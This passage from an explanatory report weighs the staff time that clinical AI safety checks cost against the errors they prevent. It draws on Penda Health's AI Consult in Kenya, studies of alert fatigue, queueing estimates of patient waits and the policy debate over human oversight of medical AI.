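These times per error prevented should not be added together, because the same extra minutes produced all four improvements. In 1,000 visits, the tool would add about 57 hours and prevent about 55 diagnostic errors, 72 treatment errors, 88 history errors and 36 investigation errors. Some of these errors would occur in the same visit.

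The calculation also uses medians, but a clinic's total workload depends on the average time per visit. The extra time was greatest in visits with many checks, so the average increase may be larger than the median increase.

In the hour spent per diagnostic error averted, a clinician could complete nearly five ordinary visits. That time could be worthwhile for catching a missed heart defect but not for correcting a vague label on a cold. The raters counted both serious and minor mistakes as errors, so the average time per error averted is a poor guide to the time needed to prevent harm.

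The trial allows a rough estimate of the staff time needed to prevent one treatment failure. If the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, clinicians must use it with 200 patients to prevent one. That takes more than 11 hours at 3.42 extra minutes per visit, or about three hours and twenty minutes at one extra minute. The tool may prevent no failures, in which case the extra time brings only better notes and lower antibiotic costs.

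Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits and treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda. They assumed it would help equally in all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits. But 36% of visits during the rollout were of kinds the study left out, where the AI usually has few notes to check. Without those visits, the estimates fall to about 14,000 and 18,000. The extra time would be about 14,600 hours a year, or the work of seven clinicians at 2,000 hours each.

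### What the extra minutes do to a queue

The queueing formula from the commit-first example also shows how the rollout study's longer visits could affect waits. In symbols, with S for the average visit length and ρ for the share of time that the clinician is busy (S divided by the average time between arrivals), it is:

average wait = S × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

Suppose that one clinician receives a patient every 20 minutes on average. If visits average 13.01 minutes, the clinician is busy 65.05% of the time, and the average wait is 13.01 × 0.6505 ÷ 0.3495, or about 24 minutes. If visits are 26% longer, averaging 16.43 minutes, the clinician is busy 82.15% of the time, and the average wait roughly triples to 16.43 × 0.8215 ÷ 0.1785, or about 76 minutes.

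The wait rises so steeply because the formula divides by the clinician's free time, which the longer visits cut roughly in half, from 35% to 18%. Clinicians need that time to catch up after several patients arrive together or one visit runs long.

| Patients arriving per hour | Clinician busy, 13.01-minute visits | Average wait | Clinician busy, 16.43-minute visits | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
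| 1 | 22% | 4 minutes | 27% | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 43% | 10 minutes | 55% | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 65% | 24 minutes | 82% | 76 minutes |
| 3.5 | 76% | 41 minutes | 96% | More than 6 hours |
| 4 | 87% | 85 minutes | Over 100% | The queue never stops growing |

With the longer visits, a clinician can see at most about 3.7 patients an hour, down from about 4.6. As arrivals approach that limit, the wait grows without bound, and beyond it the clinician falls further behind every hour. A real clinic would not reach a six-hour average wait in a single day, because such a queue takes a long time to build.

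The formula assumes that visit lengths follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution (many short visits and a few very long ones), that arrivals keep a steady average rate, and that nobody leaves the queue. The answer depends on these and other simplifications:

- **Visit lengths.** Real visits vary less than the formula assumes. With an 11-minute median, an exponential distribution would put the middle half of visits between about 5 and 22 minutes, but in the trial it was 7 to 17. If visits varied as much as they did in the trial, the two waits would be about 19 and 58 minutes.
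- **Medians.** The example treats the study's medians as averages. A few long visits usually raise the average above the median. In an exponential distribution, a median of 16.43 minutes means an average of 23.7, and a clinician receiving a patient every 20 minutes could not keep up at all.
- **Steady arrivals.** Clinics usually have busy mornings or evenings. Waits at those times would be longer than the averages in the table.
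- **One clinician.** Colleagues who share a queue can cover for each other. If two clinicians share six arrivals an hour, the same change in visit length raises the average wait from about 10 minutes to about 34.

Some of these corrections would raise the estimated waits and others would lower them, so the 24- and 76-minute figures show how quickly waits can grow but do not predict the wait at Penda. If the trial's figures are right and the tool adds at most one minute to an 11-minute visit, three arrivals an hour would give an average wait of about 13 minutes without the tool and 18 with it. Whether the delay is small or serious therefore depends heavily on which study's timing is more accurate.

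Three patients an hour is a realistic workload, about what each clinician on Njeri's team would see in a busy hour if two were on duty. During the rollout, Penda's clinics averaged about 70 visits a day each, or about three an hour around the clock, although some were quick requests for medicine. A rural nurse who sees 70 patients in a day does not have time to spend 13 minutes on each, let alone 16.

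### Who waits

Any benefit from the extra minutes goes to the patient being seen, while everyone in the queue, and everyone who arrives before it clears, waits longer. In the example with three arrivals an hour, each patient waits about 51 minutes longer on average, and patients would spend a total of more than 15 extra hours waiting for every diagnostic error averted. With one arrival an hour, that total would be about 47 minutes.

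Everyone who waits to be seen also gets a visit with the tool, so patients as a group both wait longer and benefit. But a longer wait is worse for a worker who loses pay, a parent with other children at home and anyone whose condition is getting worse. If nobody at the clinic sorts patients by urgency, a baby with pneumonia may wait behind several people with colds. Some patients will leave without seeing a clinician, and they may be the ones who would find it hardest to come back.

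Staff carry some of the burden too. If the clinic closes at a fixed time, the clinician either works late or shortens the last visits, and shorter visits may bring back the errors that the tool was supposed to prevent.

Neither study reported how long patients waited. Comparing the two groups would not have shown the tool's full effect on waiting, because clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same clinics. A slow visit could delay patients in both groups, and clinicians without the tool may have seen more patients to make up for their colleagues' longer visits. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to compare whole clinics with and without the tool, or the same clinic before and after it adopted the tool.

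Patient satisfaction data do not fill this gap. In the trial, 95% of the 826 patients who answered a survey thought their consultation was the right length, and satisfaction was the same in both groups. The question was about time with the clinician, and patients who had left the queue could not answer it.

AI can also shorten visits, at least when it takes the patient's history beforehand. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some patients told a chatbot about their symptoms before they saw a specialist, and the chatbot wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot by themselves and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. The patients spent some of their own time to save the doctor's, whereas AI Consult's checks take place during the visit, while everyone else in the queue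 waits.

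## Why do staff experience safety checks as a burden?

Staff resent safety checks partly because the checks take time. They also complain about warnings they have already dismissed, advice their clinic has no means of following, and boxes they must tick to show that they considered something. Designers can fix the causes of some of these complaints, but others are about tedious work that protects patients.

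### Too many warnings, or the same one again

Researchers have two main explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, where clinicians get more warnings than they can sort through, especially when many are useless. The other is desensitisation, where clinicians get used to a warning over the months and respond less even to a good one. Overload calls for fewer and better warnings, while desensitisation calls for retiring old warnings or changing how they look.

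Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations using records from a network of health centres that serves poorer patients in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, 112 primary care clinicians handled about 430,000 visits. The software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as an overdue vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

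The results mostly supported the overload explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that a clinician had already received for the same patient that year rose by five percentage points. About a quarter of reminders were such repeats, and clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats.

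A 30% drop is steep enough that adding reminders can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, and each reminder added or removed changes the acceptance rate by the same proportion.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41 |
| 2 | 29% | 57 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
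| 5 | 10% | 49 |

Under these assumptions, a fourth reminder lowers the total number of reminders a clinician acts on. Clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2 per visit, so many may already have been past that point. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not experimentally add reminders. Clinicians who get many reminders may differ in other ways, so the exact turning point is only an illustration.

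The evidence against desensitisation is weaker. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders for long enough to see a trend. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had by then been vaccinated elsewhere. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation probably occurs with some alerts.

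More surprisingly, clinicians who saw more patients per year were no less likely to accept alerts. Crowding may still do harm, because a yearly total doesn't show which hours were rushed, and a part-time clinician in a packed clinic would have a low total. The study had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

### What doctors do with warnings they are tired of

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in three Australian states. Several said their alert fatigue came and went with their workload, and was worse on ward rounds, late at night, and on after-hours shifts when they covered several wards. These doctors worked in urban hospitals, but a rural hospital with a single doctor on duty at night presumably has similar conditions on every night shift.

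The doctors described three different experiences that researchers usually lump together as alert fatigue. Sometimes they did not notice an alert. Sometimes they recognised it by its title or layout and closed it without reading further, which one doctor compared to playing whack-a-mole. And sometimes they tried to work out what the alert meant and struggled to decide what to do about it. Doctors who closed alerts on sight often did not feel tired by them, and many thought they were being efficient. Doctors consistently found interpreting unclear alerts exhausting. Some eventually gave up and began closing unclear alerts quickly too, which Newton and colleagues think may protect doctors from overload.

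This makes complaints hard to interpret. A doctor who reads every alert may complain more than one who closes them all on sight. If complaints about a new tool decrease after a few months, its designers may have improved it, or staff may have stopped reading the alerts.

The doctors objected to irrelevant or repetitive alerts and to getting several at once, but seldom to the total number. Timing also mattered. One doctor described opening a patient's record with a specific goal and getting a prompt about the patient's resuscitation plan, which was not a priority at that moment. Newly arrived doctors watched colleagues grumble and click past alerts, then did the same. Penda's "peer champions" were an attempt to use the same kind of influence to encourage colleagues to engage with alerts.

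Extra effort did not always cause resentment. Some doctors approved of having to give a reason for overriding an important alert, because it forced them to at least skim the text. One doctor reasoned that an alert with a "not now" button could not be very important. Another was grateful for alerts about take-home medicines, since a mistake there could be disastrous and the doctor would be legally responsible.

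None of these alerts came from a language model, as far as the researchers know. AI could make alerts more relevant, which would remove one cause of fatigue. But if each patient's alert were newly written, staff couldn't recognize it by sight and would have to read it, and reading alerts tired the Australian doctors most.

### Warnings that ignore local conditions

Penda surveyed its clinicians anonymously at the end of AI Consult's rollout in early 2025. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool (63%) and 23 of the 49 without it (47%) replied, so Korom and colleagues advise caution about the results. The comments are still the most direct account of how clinicians in a busy African clinic experience an AI safety check.

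One clinician wrote that the tool takes a lot of time because it requires adequate notes on the patient's history and examination. Another asked Penda to keep updating it with drugs available locally and treatments that a clinic with few resources can provide. Others wanted it to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely, or complained that its advice on the same patient kept changing.

The most telling comments were about red alerts. One clinician got a red alert for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything and could not keep medicine down. Another got one after giving a single dose on the spot, because the AI classed the treatment as incomplete. If these accounts are accurate, the clinicians had already considered the problem, and the only new information in the alert was that the software had marked their decision as a mistake. They then had to either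 close the alert and leave the visit in red or rewrite the notes until the colour changed.

A Chinese system had worse problems of this kind. For *“Brilliant AI Doctor” in Rural China* (2021), Wang, Wang and colleagues spent ten days observing clinics in Pinggu, a rural area of Beijing, and interviewed 22 clinicians at six of them. The software, Brilliant Doctor, suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. It predated today's language models, and the clinics had used it for about six months.

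Brilliant Doctor's designers assumed a textbook consultation, which takes at least ten minutes. Visits in these clinics took two to four minutes, and clinicians typed the symptoms while the patient was still describing them. To use the software fully, a clinician had to click through about 50 questions. One participant said a doctor typically saw 75 patients a day. At ten minutes each, those visits would take 12.5 hours.

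Some of the questions, such as whether a patient was married, made no sense to the clinicians. One physician did not ask the patient these questions but still had to click "Not applicable" to reach the next page. He tried this part of the system a couple of times and never used it again.

Clinicians estimated that 80% of patients did not need a diagnosis because they came for a repeat prescription or for a referral to a larger hospital, which the rules required them to get from their local clinic first. For the others, the software recommended tests the clinics could not do, such as CT scans, and medicines they did not stock. Clinicians kept handwritten lists of the drugs available that week. The software's window also popped up whenever they opened a patient's record and could cover the "Save" button.

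Yet the clinicians were optimistic about AI. They liked the parts of Brilliant Doctor that they could use when they chose, such as a search engine for drug information and a collection of similar past cases, which one physician browsed when no patients were waiting. Another suggested putting the AI in the lobby to ask patients screening questions, which would reduce doctors' workload. These views may be more favorable than average, since 12 of the 18 clinics the researchers approached did not take part.

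A tool that gives good advice is still a burden if staff have to record everything twice. In *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system*, Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues (2026) evaluated a language model tool for diabetes, high blood pressure and similar conditions at ten health facilities in Kiambu County, Kenya. Expert physicians agreed fully with 67% of 300 recommendations and partly with another 26%. But clinicians also had to keep paper records, and this duplicate data entry emerged as the main obstacle to using the tool in interviews with 11 people. Of the 29 clinicians surveyed, 86% rated their computer skills as moderate or good, so inexperience with computers probably wasn't the main problem.

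In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying out Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease. Nurses photographed the back of each patient's eye, and the software checked for signs of damage. It rejected photos that were too blurred or dark, which was sensible in principle because it might have missed damage in them.

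This check might seldom have mattered in a well-lit hospital, but lighting varied between the clinics, and nurses sometimes disagreed with the software about whether a photo was usable. Under the original rules, every patient with an ungradable photo had to see an eye specialist. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, a post on Google's blog, that the team changed this rule after watching the nurses at work. Specialists began reviewing these photos alongside the patient's medical records, which spared some patients the journey, the missed work and the worry. The software was as cautious as before, but specialists, rather than patients, now did most of the extra work this created.

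### Being told something and being asked to confirm it

Some checks give the worker new information, while others only record that the worker responded. Njeri changed what she did after her software alerted her that the baby's heart rate was high enough to be worth investigating. The Chinese physician who clicked "Not applicable" learned nothing from the prompt and entered information that the software did not need.

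Modi (2026) calls much of this second kind of task "verification work" in the opinion article *When AI Becomes Extra Work*. For example, an AI flags a hospital patient as high risk. The clinician has already examined the patient and made the same judgement, but must still check the data behind the score, acknowledge the alert, and record whether they agree. Modi considers it reasonable for staff to resist when such tasks pile up and nobody takes other work away.

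Whether a check is informative depends on who receives it. In the New York study, nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can prescribe) accepted 0.9% of drug warnings and physicians accepted 0.2%. Both groups rejected nearly all warnings, but Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may accept more because they have had less training in pharmacology. Kenyan clinical officers, who also train for less time than physicians, may likewise learn something from warnings that a specialist would find obvious. Studies of physicians in rich countries could therefore underestimate how useful the same warnings would be in Kenya.

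Whether a warning feels like a burden also depends on when it appears. A warning that two drugs interact is useful on the day a clinician first prescribes them together. If the patient has taken both for a year without trouble, the clinician who sees the same warning is mostly repeating an earlier decision. Software can tell these cases apart if it keeps a record of earlier responses. Ancker and colleagues think that removing repeated warnings for the same patient is a promising way to reduce overrides.

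A check that only creates a record can still be worthwhile. A log of acknowledgements would have helped Penda learn from the death of the infant with low oxygen. But managers can easily underestimate the burden, because clinicians do the clicking during a visit and the organisation benefits weeks later. Software can create much of the record automatically by logging which warnings appeared and whether the plan changed afterwards.

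Record-keeping can also affect decisions. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a thyroid lump and judges it harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's view may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. To reject it, the doctor must write a justification and reassure the patient, and may be liable for the delay if the AI was right. Rejecting the advice therefore takes more work and carries more personal risk, even when the doctor is correct.

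A tired clinician in this position might accept the AI's view without believing it, and the log would record this as agreement. Modi warns that the pressure to accept grows when an organisation monitors overrides. Penda's practice of ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate could have added to this pressure, although Korom and colleagues present the ranking as encouragement and did not test for this effect.

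### Oversight rules that assume somebody is free

Much of this work exists because regulators want a person to check AI outputs. According to Toro-Tobon, as of May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommended that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further and requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including medical ones. Such rules make a person responsible for checking, but clinics still have to find the staff time to do it.

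Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises an article that gives four conditions human oversight must meet to protect patients. The person overseeing the AI needs to know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice.

The clinicians whom Wang and colleagues interviewed had only a few minutes per visit, and most had received very little training in the software. They could reject the AI's suggestions, but government rules did not let them record a diagnosis of high blood pressure, only that the patient's reading was high and needed further examination. If they disagreed with the AI about a possible pneumonia, they could not order the scan needed to settle the question.

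In June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that human oversight of healthcare AI often reassures people but does little to prevent harm. They gave three reasons. AI can spread existing inequalities on a much larger scale than any single clinician could. A lone reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, may miss harms to particular groups of patients. And clinicians work under constraints that leave them unable to question the output properly. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces their summary and some extracts.

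The third reason applies most directly to clinics with few staff. In many poorer countries, clinicians care for very large numbers of patients with little time and few tests. Abulibdeh and colleagues conclude that oversight models which depend on continuous human availability are "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" in such settings. The extracts do not explain how oversight could add risk, but one possibility is that a regulator approves a less reliable tool because a clinician will check its output. If the clinician has no time to do so, patients get the less reliable tool without the safeguard that justified it.

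This argument is persuasive for tools whose output takes effect unless someone objects. It is weaker for AI Consult, where the clinician makes the plan and the AI checks it. If a clinician closes a red alert without reading it, the patient misses a possible benefit but mostly gets the care they would have had with no AI. Advice that clinicians adopt without much thought is more dangerous. Even then, Penda's clinicians kept some of the AI's harmful recommendations out of their notes, which offers some protection, though not much.

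Abulibdeh and colleagues want the AI to act as one voice in a discussion about the patient, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, similarly argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation and use it safely. A small clinic may have good reason to agree, because it cannot test a model before using it. But moving the checks elsewhere helps only if someone there does them, and many poorer countries also have few people who could.

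### Does it help to make one person responsible?

A common justification for confirmation steps is that people check more carefully when they know they will be blamed for mistakes. Liu and Wu tested this idea in an online trial (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, 2026). They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed the attention checks, 24 in each group.

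Each physician worked through ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. They gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and explanation from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, they went on to the next case. If not, the software gave them the option to change theirs. At the start, the first group read that physicians were fully responsible for the outcome, and the second read that physicians shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. The third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", saw a reminder about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group saw no messages about responsibility.

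| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Average gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. They may have already assumed it, as doctors in ordinary practice usually do. Physicians who saw the reminder at the moment of disagreement had a diagnostic accuracy 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). They also reported a lower mental load, so a step that improves decisions does not have to feel like a burden.

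The timing probably helped. A reminder that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree takes no time in other cases. It also comes while the physician still has a decision to make, whereas a statement at the start comes before there is anything to check. But this design depends on a commit-first step, because the software cannot detect a disagreement until the physician has recorded a judgment.

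Physicians in the shared-responsibility group agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did. They also seem to have ended up less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. This is puzzling because more changes should have produced more correct answers if the AI was mostly right. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility may have led these physicians to leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

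The physicians faced no real patients or legal consequences, and each saw only ten cases. Liu and Wu acknowledge that the reminders might lose their effect as physicians get used to them. A clinic could try the reminders cheaply, but it should not expect a gain of 12 points.

### When a complaint points to bad design

Staff dislike of a check is not enough reason for designers to remove it, because people can be poor judges of which checks help them, as the nutrition experiment showed. A clinician who has to reconsider an antibiotic may also resent the interruption more when the alert is right, because it then means extra work and an awkward conversation with the patient.

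Staff can also value a tool that annoys them. All 36 Penda clinicians who had AI Consult and answered the survey said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. The response rate was low, but even if all 21 clinicians who did not reply thought the tool was useless, 36 of 57 would still have seen an improvement. The survey was anonymous, which makes flattery less likely, although it followed several weeks in which managers praised clinicians for using the tool well.

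More respondents were "somewhat satisfied" (58%) than "very satisfied" (42%), which is consistent with people finding the tool both useful and tiring. The question about quality also did not cover whether the improvement was worth longer visits. A clinician could believe that the tool improves care and still want it switched off on a busy day.

The wording of a complaint rarely shows whether the design is at fault. Someone has to look at the case behind it.

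| Complaint | It points to bad design if | It points to effort if |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends drugs we don't have | The clinic does not stock the drug and the patient cannot get it nearby | The clinic stocks it, but the clinician is used to prescribing another |
| It turns red when I prescribe an injection | The notes already give a good reason for the injection | A reviewer finds that tablets would have worked |
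| It keeps repeating itself | Nothing about the patient has changed since the last warning | A new test result has made the problem more urgent |
| It interrupts me | The patient has already left with the medicine | The plan can still change, and clinicians often do change it |
| I have to write too much | Staff copy the same details onto paper, or write them only to clear a warning | The missing details could change the diagnosis |

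In the complaint about injections, the clinician's account makes the alert sound clearly wrong, and it may have been. The AI may have ignored the note about vomiting, or its instructions may have classed most injections as unnecessary. But the physicians who rated the rollout visits often judged the medicine inappropriate, so some clinicians who felt sure of their prescriptions were mistaken. A manager who read ten of these cases could learn whether to change the instructions or talk to the clinician. Penda reviewed its own red alerts in roughly this way.

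The complaint about documentation is harder to settle. Longer notes probably helped clinicians with AI Consult make fewer errors in history-taking and examination. Some of the extra writing therefore did what Penda wanted, and the clinician who objected to it was objecting to the effort. But when the waiting room is full, that effort makes other patients wait longer, as the queueing example showed, and a clinician who says the notes take too long may be the first to notice the delay.

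## When is an interruption worth the time it takes?

An interruption takes time from other patients and often achieves nothing. The warning may be wrong, the clinician may dismiss it, or the mistake may be too small to matter. Designers choosing which warnings should interrupt staff therefore have to weigh the harm an interruption is likely to prevent against the time and attention it takes.

### A decision rule

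A tool should interrupt when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. The expected benefit is the chance that the warning is right, times the added chance that interrupting gets the error fixed, times the harm that fixing it averts. The cost is the time taken, times the value of a minute at the current workload, plus the attention lost for later warnings. In symbols, interrupt when:

q × r × h > c × v + a

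| Symbol | Meaning | Rough guide from Penda's clinics |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the warning is right | 0.3 to 0.9, depending on what counts as right |
| r | Added chance that interrupting gets the error fixed | 0.2 to 0.3, after coaching |
| h | Harm averted by fixing the error, in minutes of clinic time | Unknown |
| c | Minutes that the interruption takes | Up to 2.5 in the trial, about 8.5 in the rollout |
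| v | Value of a minute at the current workload | Depends on how many people are waiting |
| a | Attention lost for later warnings, in minutes of clinic time | Unknown |

The rough estimate of r comes from the end of Penda's rollout. Clinicians who saw the alerts cleared about 43% of the visits that started red, while clinicians in shadow mode, who saw no alerts, cleared between 11% and 20% of theirs. Only the difference counts towards r, because clinicians would have fixed the other mistakes without an interruption. The rough estimate of c is the extra time per visit divided by the share of visits that started red, roughly 40%. It is probably too high, since clinicians also spent some of that time on yellow alerts and fuller notes.

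The value of a minute, v, is 1 when nobody is waiting. If four people are waiting, an extra minute with the current patient takes one minute from the clinic and one from each of them, so v is 5 if waiting counts as much as care. Most people would probably count waiting for less, which lowers v, but the extra minute also delays anyone who arrives before the queue clears, which raises it.

The next table applies the rule to two warnings. All the numbers are invented. Each interruption takes two minutes, and a is 0.

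| | Serious warning | Minor warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is right (q) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Added chance of a fix (r) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Harm averted (h) | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Expected benefit (q × r × h) | 18 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Cost in a quiet clinic (v = 1) | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Cost in a busy clinic (v = 5) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Interrupt? | In both clinics | Only in the quiet clinic |

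The serious warning is worth its two minutes until v reaches 9, but the minor one only until v reaches 1.2, which is almost as soon as anyone is waiting. These results also depend heavily on c. If an interruption took 8.5 minutes, as the rollout figures suggest, the serious warning would be worthwhile in the quiet clinic but not in the busy one, where the total would exceed 42 minutes.

### The numbers nobody has

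Even q depends on how accuracy is defined. In the Kenyan trial, physicians rated 92% of red alerts as safe and appropriate, but in the rollout, physicians found errors in only 29% to 68% of the parts of visits that ended red. Advice to recheck a temperature, for example, can be appropriate even if the temperature turns out to be normal. A stricter test requires someone to examine the patient. In the Nigerian study *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, physicians at the clinics saw the same patients as the health workers, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

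The harm averted, h, is much harder to estimate, because most errors do no visible harm. At Penda, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed in only about 2%. Even if errors caused all of those failures, only about one error in 25 led to one. A clinic that sets h at 120 minutes for an ordinary treatment error is valuing each failure at about 50 hours of clinic time. Failures range from a return visit about a cough, for which 50 hours is far too much, to a death, for which it is far too little.

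A larger trial could narrow the range, but Bilal Mateen, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, 15 times as many as the trial analysed. Few clinic networks could run a trial that large, so a break-even figure is more practical. With the serious warning's q and r, a two-minute interruption in the busy clinic is worth the time if h is above 67 minutes. Staff can probably judge whether missing a pneumonia is worse than losing 67 minutes of clinic time more easily than they can put an exact number on the harm.

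The attention lost, a, can matter more than the time an interruption takes. In the example based on the New York study of alert fatigue, adding a fourth reminder to each visit gains 14 acceptances per 100 visits but loses 18 acceptances of the other three reminders. If all four reminders matter equally, a is larger than the expected benefit, and the fourth reminder should not appear even if it takes no time.

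The value of a can also be negative. Penda's clinicians seem to have learned to avoid triggering red alerts, so some interruptions may have improved later visits. A rule that judges each warning only by the current visit will undervalue warnings that clinicians learn from.

### Is it right to price harm in minutes?

The minutes an interruption takes come from other patients, some of whom are also sick, so it makes sense to measure a sick child's safety in minutes, even if that sounds callous. A clinic that won't say how many minutes a safety gain is worth still makes that judgment when it decides whether to interrupt. When Penda decided not to interrupt clinicians over every gap in a patient's history, it judged that those gaps did less harm than the disruption would. Stating the number of minutes at least lets people dispute it.

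A more serious objection is that the rule lets many small losses outweigh a large one. If a missed case of meningitis counts as 10,000 lost minutes, the rule treats it as no worse than making 10,000 people each wait one minute longer. Many people would say that no number of one-minute waits can outweigh a death. A clinic that agrees could keep a short list of dangers that always trigger an interruption, such as low oxygen in an infant, and apply the rule to everything else.

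Counting only clinic minutes also leaves out harm that the clinic never has to deal with, such as when a patient gets worse and goes to a hospital, or when unnecessary antibiotics encourage drug resistance. Waiting affects some people more than others, since a day labourer may lose pay. Valuing people's time by their income would make richer patients' waiting count for more, so a public clinic would do better to count everyone's minutes equally and ask patients as well as managers to help set h.

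### Fewer and better interruptions

Severity tiers reserve interruptions for warnings with a large expected benefit and leave the rest on the screen for anyone who has time to read them. AI Consult's thresholds do this, but Korom and colleagues describe red alerts as cases with a high probability *or* severity of harm, whereas the rule multiplies the two. A warning that is 90% likely to be right about a trivial error worth 10 minutes has an expected benefit of only 1.8 minutes at an r of 0.2, so it should stay yellow. The drawback is that staff miss some real errors in the lower tiers.

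Comparing independent models can raise q. When staff are deciding whether to accept the AI's advice, disagreement between models is a reason to interrupt, as in the three-model traffic light from Pakistan. When the AI is checking the clinician's plan, agreement between models is the useful signal, because a concern is more likely to be real if a second model also raises it.

Suppose that half of a model's red alerts are right, and that a second model confirms 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Showing only confirmed alerts halves the number of interruptions and raises q, the share of displayed alerts that are right, from 0.5 to 0.8, but it hides a fifth of the real errors the first model flagged. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, and the second confirms 60% of the wrong alerts, q rises only to 0.57 and the same fifth of real errors is hidden.

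Groups of models can also give better advice to begin with. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of possible harm in AI advice, using real questions that doctors sent to specialists. According to *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), that study found that combining models made their advice safer. Neither result shows that models that agree are right often enough to decide when to interrupt a clinician.

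Another way to save time is to retire warnings that nobody acts on. In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese hospital to train a program to predict whether a doctor would accept an alert. They proposed silencing the predicted rejections, or showing them without interrupting, and emailing each doctor a weekly report. On prescriptions not used in training, the program correctly identified 87% of the accepted alerts and 83% of the rejected ones. Silencing would therefore have removed most of the alerts that doctors rejected, along with about one in eight of those they accepted.

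But the program predicts what doctors do, not whether they are right. Its inputs included the doctor's identity, so a doctor who rejected everything would soon get no interruptions, however bad the prescriptions were. At Penda in February 2025, a rule based only on clinicians' responses would have turned off the red alerts before software fixes and coaching got clinicians to act on them.

Before retiring a warning, somebody should read a sample of the cases where it appeared. If the warnings were mostly wrong, q is low and the warning should be retired. If they were right but clinicians ignored them, r is low, and better timing, clearer wording or coaching may raise it.

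### Asking someone else to check later

A remote clinician can review the AI's output after the visit without taking time from the patient in the room. Versions of this have been tried with two WhatsApp chatbots in India, both of which answer from documents that medical staff have approved.

CataractBot answers questions from patients awaiting cataract surgery and their relatives at an eye hospital in Bangalore. It replies within about nine seconds and labels the reply as unverified. A doctor, or a coordinator for questions about scheduling and insurance, then marks the reply as accurate and complete or sends a correction. If nobody responds within three hours, the question also goes to a colleague. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 55 people in the pilot said they trusted the bot because of this verification.

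*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer test, with 318 users over 24 weeks, in which verification took 160 minutes on average. The reviewers approved 66% of answers in the first four weeks and 85% in the last four, as a senior surgeon added the corrections to the chatbot's documents. Each correction could therefore save later work, unlike a click on "acknowledge".

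The chatbot also stored conflicting answers from doctors. One doctor approved washing the hair 10 days after surgery, another said two weeks, and the chatbot went on to give both answers. Reviewers left 1% of medical questions unanswered but 25% of practical ones, mostly because practical questions surged the day before surgery. Review after the fact therefore failed most often when demand was highest, as checks during a visit might.

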